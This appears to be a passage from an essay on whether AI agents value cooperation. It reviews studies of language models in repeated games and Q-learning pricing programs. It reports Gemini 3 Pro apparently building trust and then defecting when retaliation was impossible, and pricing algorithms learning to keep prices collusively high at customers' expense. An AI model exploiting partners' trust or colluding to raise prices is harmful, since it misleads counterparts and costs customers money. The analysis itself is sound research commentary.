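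The players must also know when the game ends. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its first version, which compared the models' cooperation with the prediction from backward induction even though nobody had told the models how long the game would last. Conditional cooperation can be the best policy in a game with an unknown end, so the models' cooperation was not evidence of a failure to reason or of concern for the partner.

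In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, ten of which were about cooperation. The prompt gave the current round and the total number of rounds, so the end of each game was known, and it labelled the moves with neutral letters. The table shows the share of cooperative moves in three of the ten rounds, averaged over the cooperation games.

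| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |

People typically cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of final rounds. Affonso interprets the two Opus models' cooperation as a "terminal value", something valued for its own sake. He thinks Gemini 3 Pro cooperated strategically, building up trust and exploiting it once nobody could retaliate. The models' written explanations fit this interpretation. Those from the Claude models mentioned fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round, while those from the Gemini 3 models switched from words like "trust" and "reputation" to "defect".

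The 57 per cent is Opus 4.6's average across all its opponents, which were scripted and included some that always defect. Over all rounds, it cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection. Its rate in round 10 was almost the same as in round 9, so it seems to have followed its usual policy to the end. The two-line tit-for-tat program, which values nothing, would also cooperate in the last round with a partner who had cooperated in the one before.

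Affonso acknowledges a rival explanation, that these models are not inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft by an independent researcher, provides evidence that a model can behave this way without valuing cooperation. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models in a public goods game in which four players each decide how many of 20 tokens to contribute. Each token returns 0.4 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 of it. Even when the prompt announced the last round, the largest model, with 32 billion weights, kept contributing its usual amount at all but one randomness setting. Yet it contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens in games with no fixed end than in games with one. An agent that contributed purely for the sake of contributing would have no reason to give less because the game had a fixed end.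 Teo concludes that the model retrieves a response to the general type of game and ignores which round it is in.

The Claude models are probably more capable than this one and can presumably see that nobody can retaliate after round 10, but they may not consider this before each move. Gemini 3 Pro's defection is also ambiguous. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth scores highest against tit for tat, but "defect in the last round" is also textbook advice, which some models in Bin Tareaf's audit followed when it gained them nothing.

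Affonso's results are too coarse to show whether the models value cooperation. The leading models played each opponent only once in each game, and the last-round figures for the two Opus models rest on 72 and 71 games. Those figures also combine different kinds of game, including one about whether to visit a crowded bar, where staying at home may be the selfish choice. A better test would vary how much the partner gains from cooperation in the last round. An agent that gives some weight to its partner's points should cooperate when the partner would gain many points and it would lose few, and stop when the partner would gain none. An agent that merely continues its usual policy would cooperate in both cases.

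### Training as the source of the disposition

The Claude models did not learn to cooperate from playing these games. They cooperated in every first round, before they had any experience of their opponents, and their weights did not change during play.

The differences between developers also suggest that the disposition comes from training. Four of the Claude models had overall cooperation rates between 69 and 72 per cent. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8 to 57 per cent over several generations. All the models played the same games, and they differed much less in coordination games. Affonso suspects that the differences come from the training developers use to shape a model's conduct, but he cannot identify the cause because the models differ in many other ways. Teo's comparison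 is narrower and better controlled. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, models trained to follow instructions contributed more in the first round than base models did, and no other setting he varied affected first-round contributions as much.

If developers reward a model's answers for being fair and considerate, they are rewarding the conduct itself rather than the points it earns in a game. A model trained this way could keep cooperating even when it gains nothing by it, which looks more like valuing cooperation for its own sake than anything the Q-learning programs did. But it would not have inferred from its payoffs that cooperation is beneficial.

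A final value can still begin as an instrumental one. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that people first want money for what it buys and may come to want it for itself, and that virtue can develop in the same way. Something similar happens briefly in Q-learning when defecting starts to bring higher rewards, because the program keeps cooperating until new rounds correct its old estimates. If its weights were frozen, the program would never make this correction and would cooperate indefinitely for no further benefit. We could describe it either as valuing cooperation for its own sake or as acting on outdated information. Mill's miser, however, knows that he will never spend the money and wants it anyway, while the program has no equivalent knowledge.

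### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Learning to cooperate can also be bad for everyone outside the group. Two sellers face a social dilemma, because each can gain customers by undercutting the other, but both earn more if both keep prices high. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that Q-learning programs can learn to keep prices high without being told to and without communicating. Their study became the main evidence that pricing software might form cartels on its own.

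Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and a discount factor of 0.95. Each program chooses among 15 prices and observes only the two prices of the previous round, so it has to distinguish 225 situations. If each seller gave the best reply to the other's price, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist would charge about 1.93. The programs settled on 1.78 on average, two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. By the model's demand formula, each seller then earns about 44 per cent more than at the competitive price. Customers pay 20 per cent more, and the share who buy anything drops from 94 to 83 per cent.

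Calvano and colleagues also forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price too, and both then returned to the old level. The researchers interpreted this as a scheme of reward and punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable, much as grim trigger does in the donation game. In the repetition, nearly every pair responded the same way, and the single cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs.

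Further tests suggest that the programs had not learned to punish. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which benefits the other seller, but the other program usually responded to this too by cutting its price. In 914 pairs, prices ended up at the same level, or in the same cycle, from all 225 starting points, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance. The programs also ignored a real threat of punishment, as 77 per cent of them undercut, within four rounds, a seller that charged a high price until undercut and then charged the competitive price forever.

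The cooperation also did not carry over to new partners. When the researchers paired programs from different training runs and switched off learning, prices fell from 67 to 13 per cent of the way between the competitive and the monopoly level. Even against its own partner, a program that planned its price cuts optimally could have earned 17.5 per cent more on average. The programs therefore kept prices high mostly because they had stopped exploring and never found the better plans. They had learned a way of pricing that worked with one partner, but had not even learned that cooperation pays in general.

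Such software can still do harm. If learning continues, newly paired programs can coordinate again, though this took tens of thousands of rounds in Calvano and colleagues' experiments. Other algorithms may also learn more than these lookup tables did. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that some more advanced ones reach collusive prices much faster, and that in some runs each seller's policy is a best reply to the other's. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that even simple programs that estimate demand and then set the best price can end up charging above competitive prices without any threats.

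*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations. In local markets with two sellers, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This is consistent with the software having learned to coordinate, although margins alone are not enough to establish what it learned.

A seller that valued cooperation with its rival for its own sake would be no better for customers. It would keep its price high even when it could profit by undercutting, which would make it a more loyal member of the cartel. Locke's robbers likewise keep faith with one another but rob the next traveller. To recognize anything wrong with the high prices, a seller would have to count its customers' losses as well as its rival's. Those losses are not part of its reward, so it would not learn to count them from further play unless customers or regulators made ignoring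 them unprofitable.
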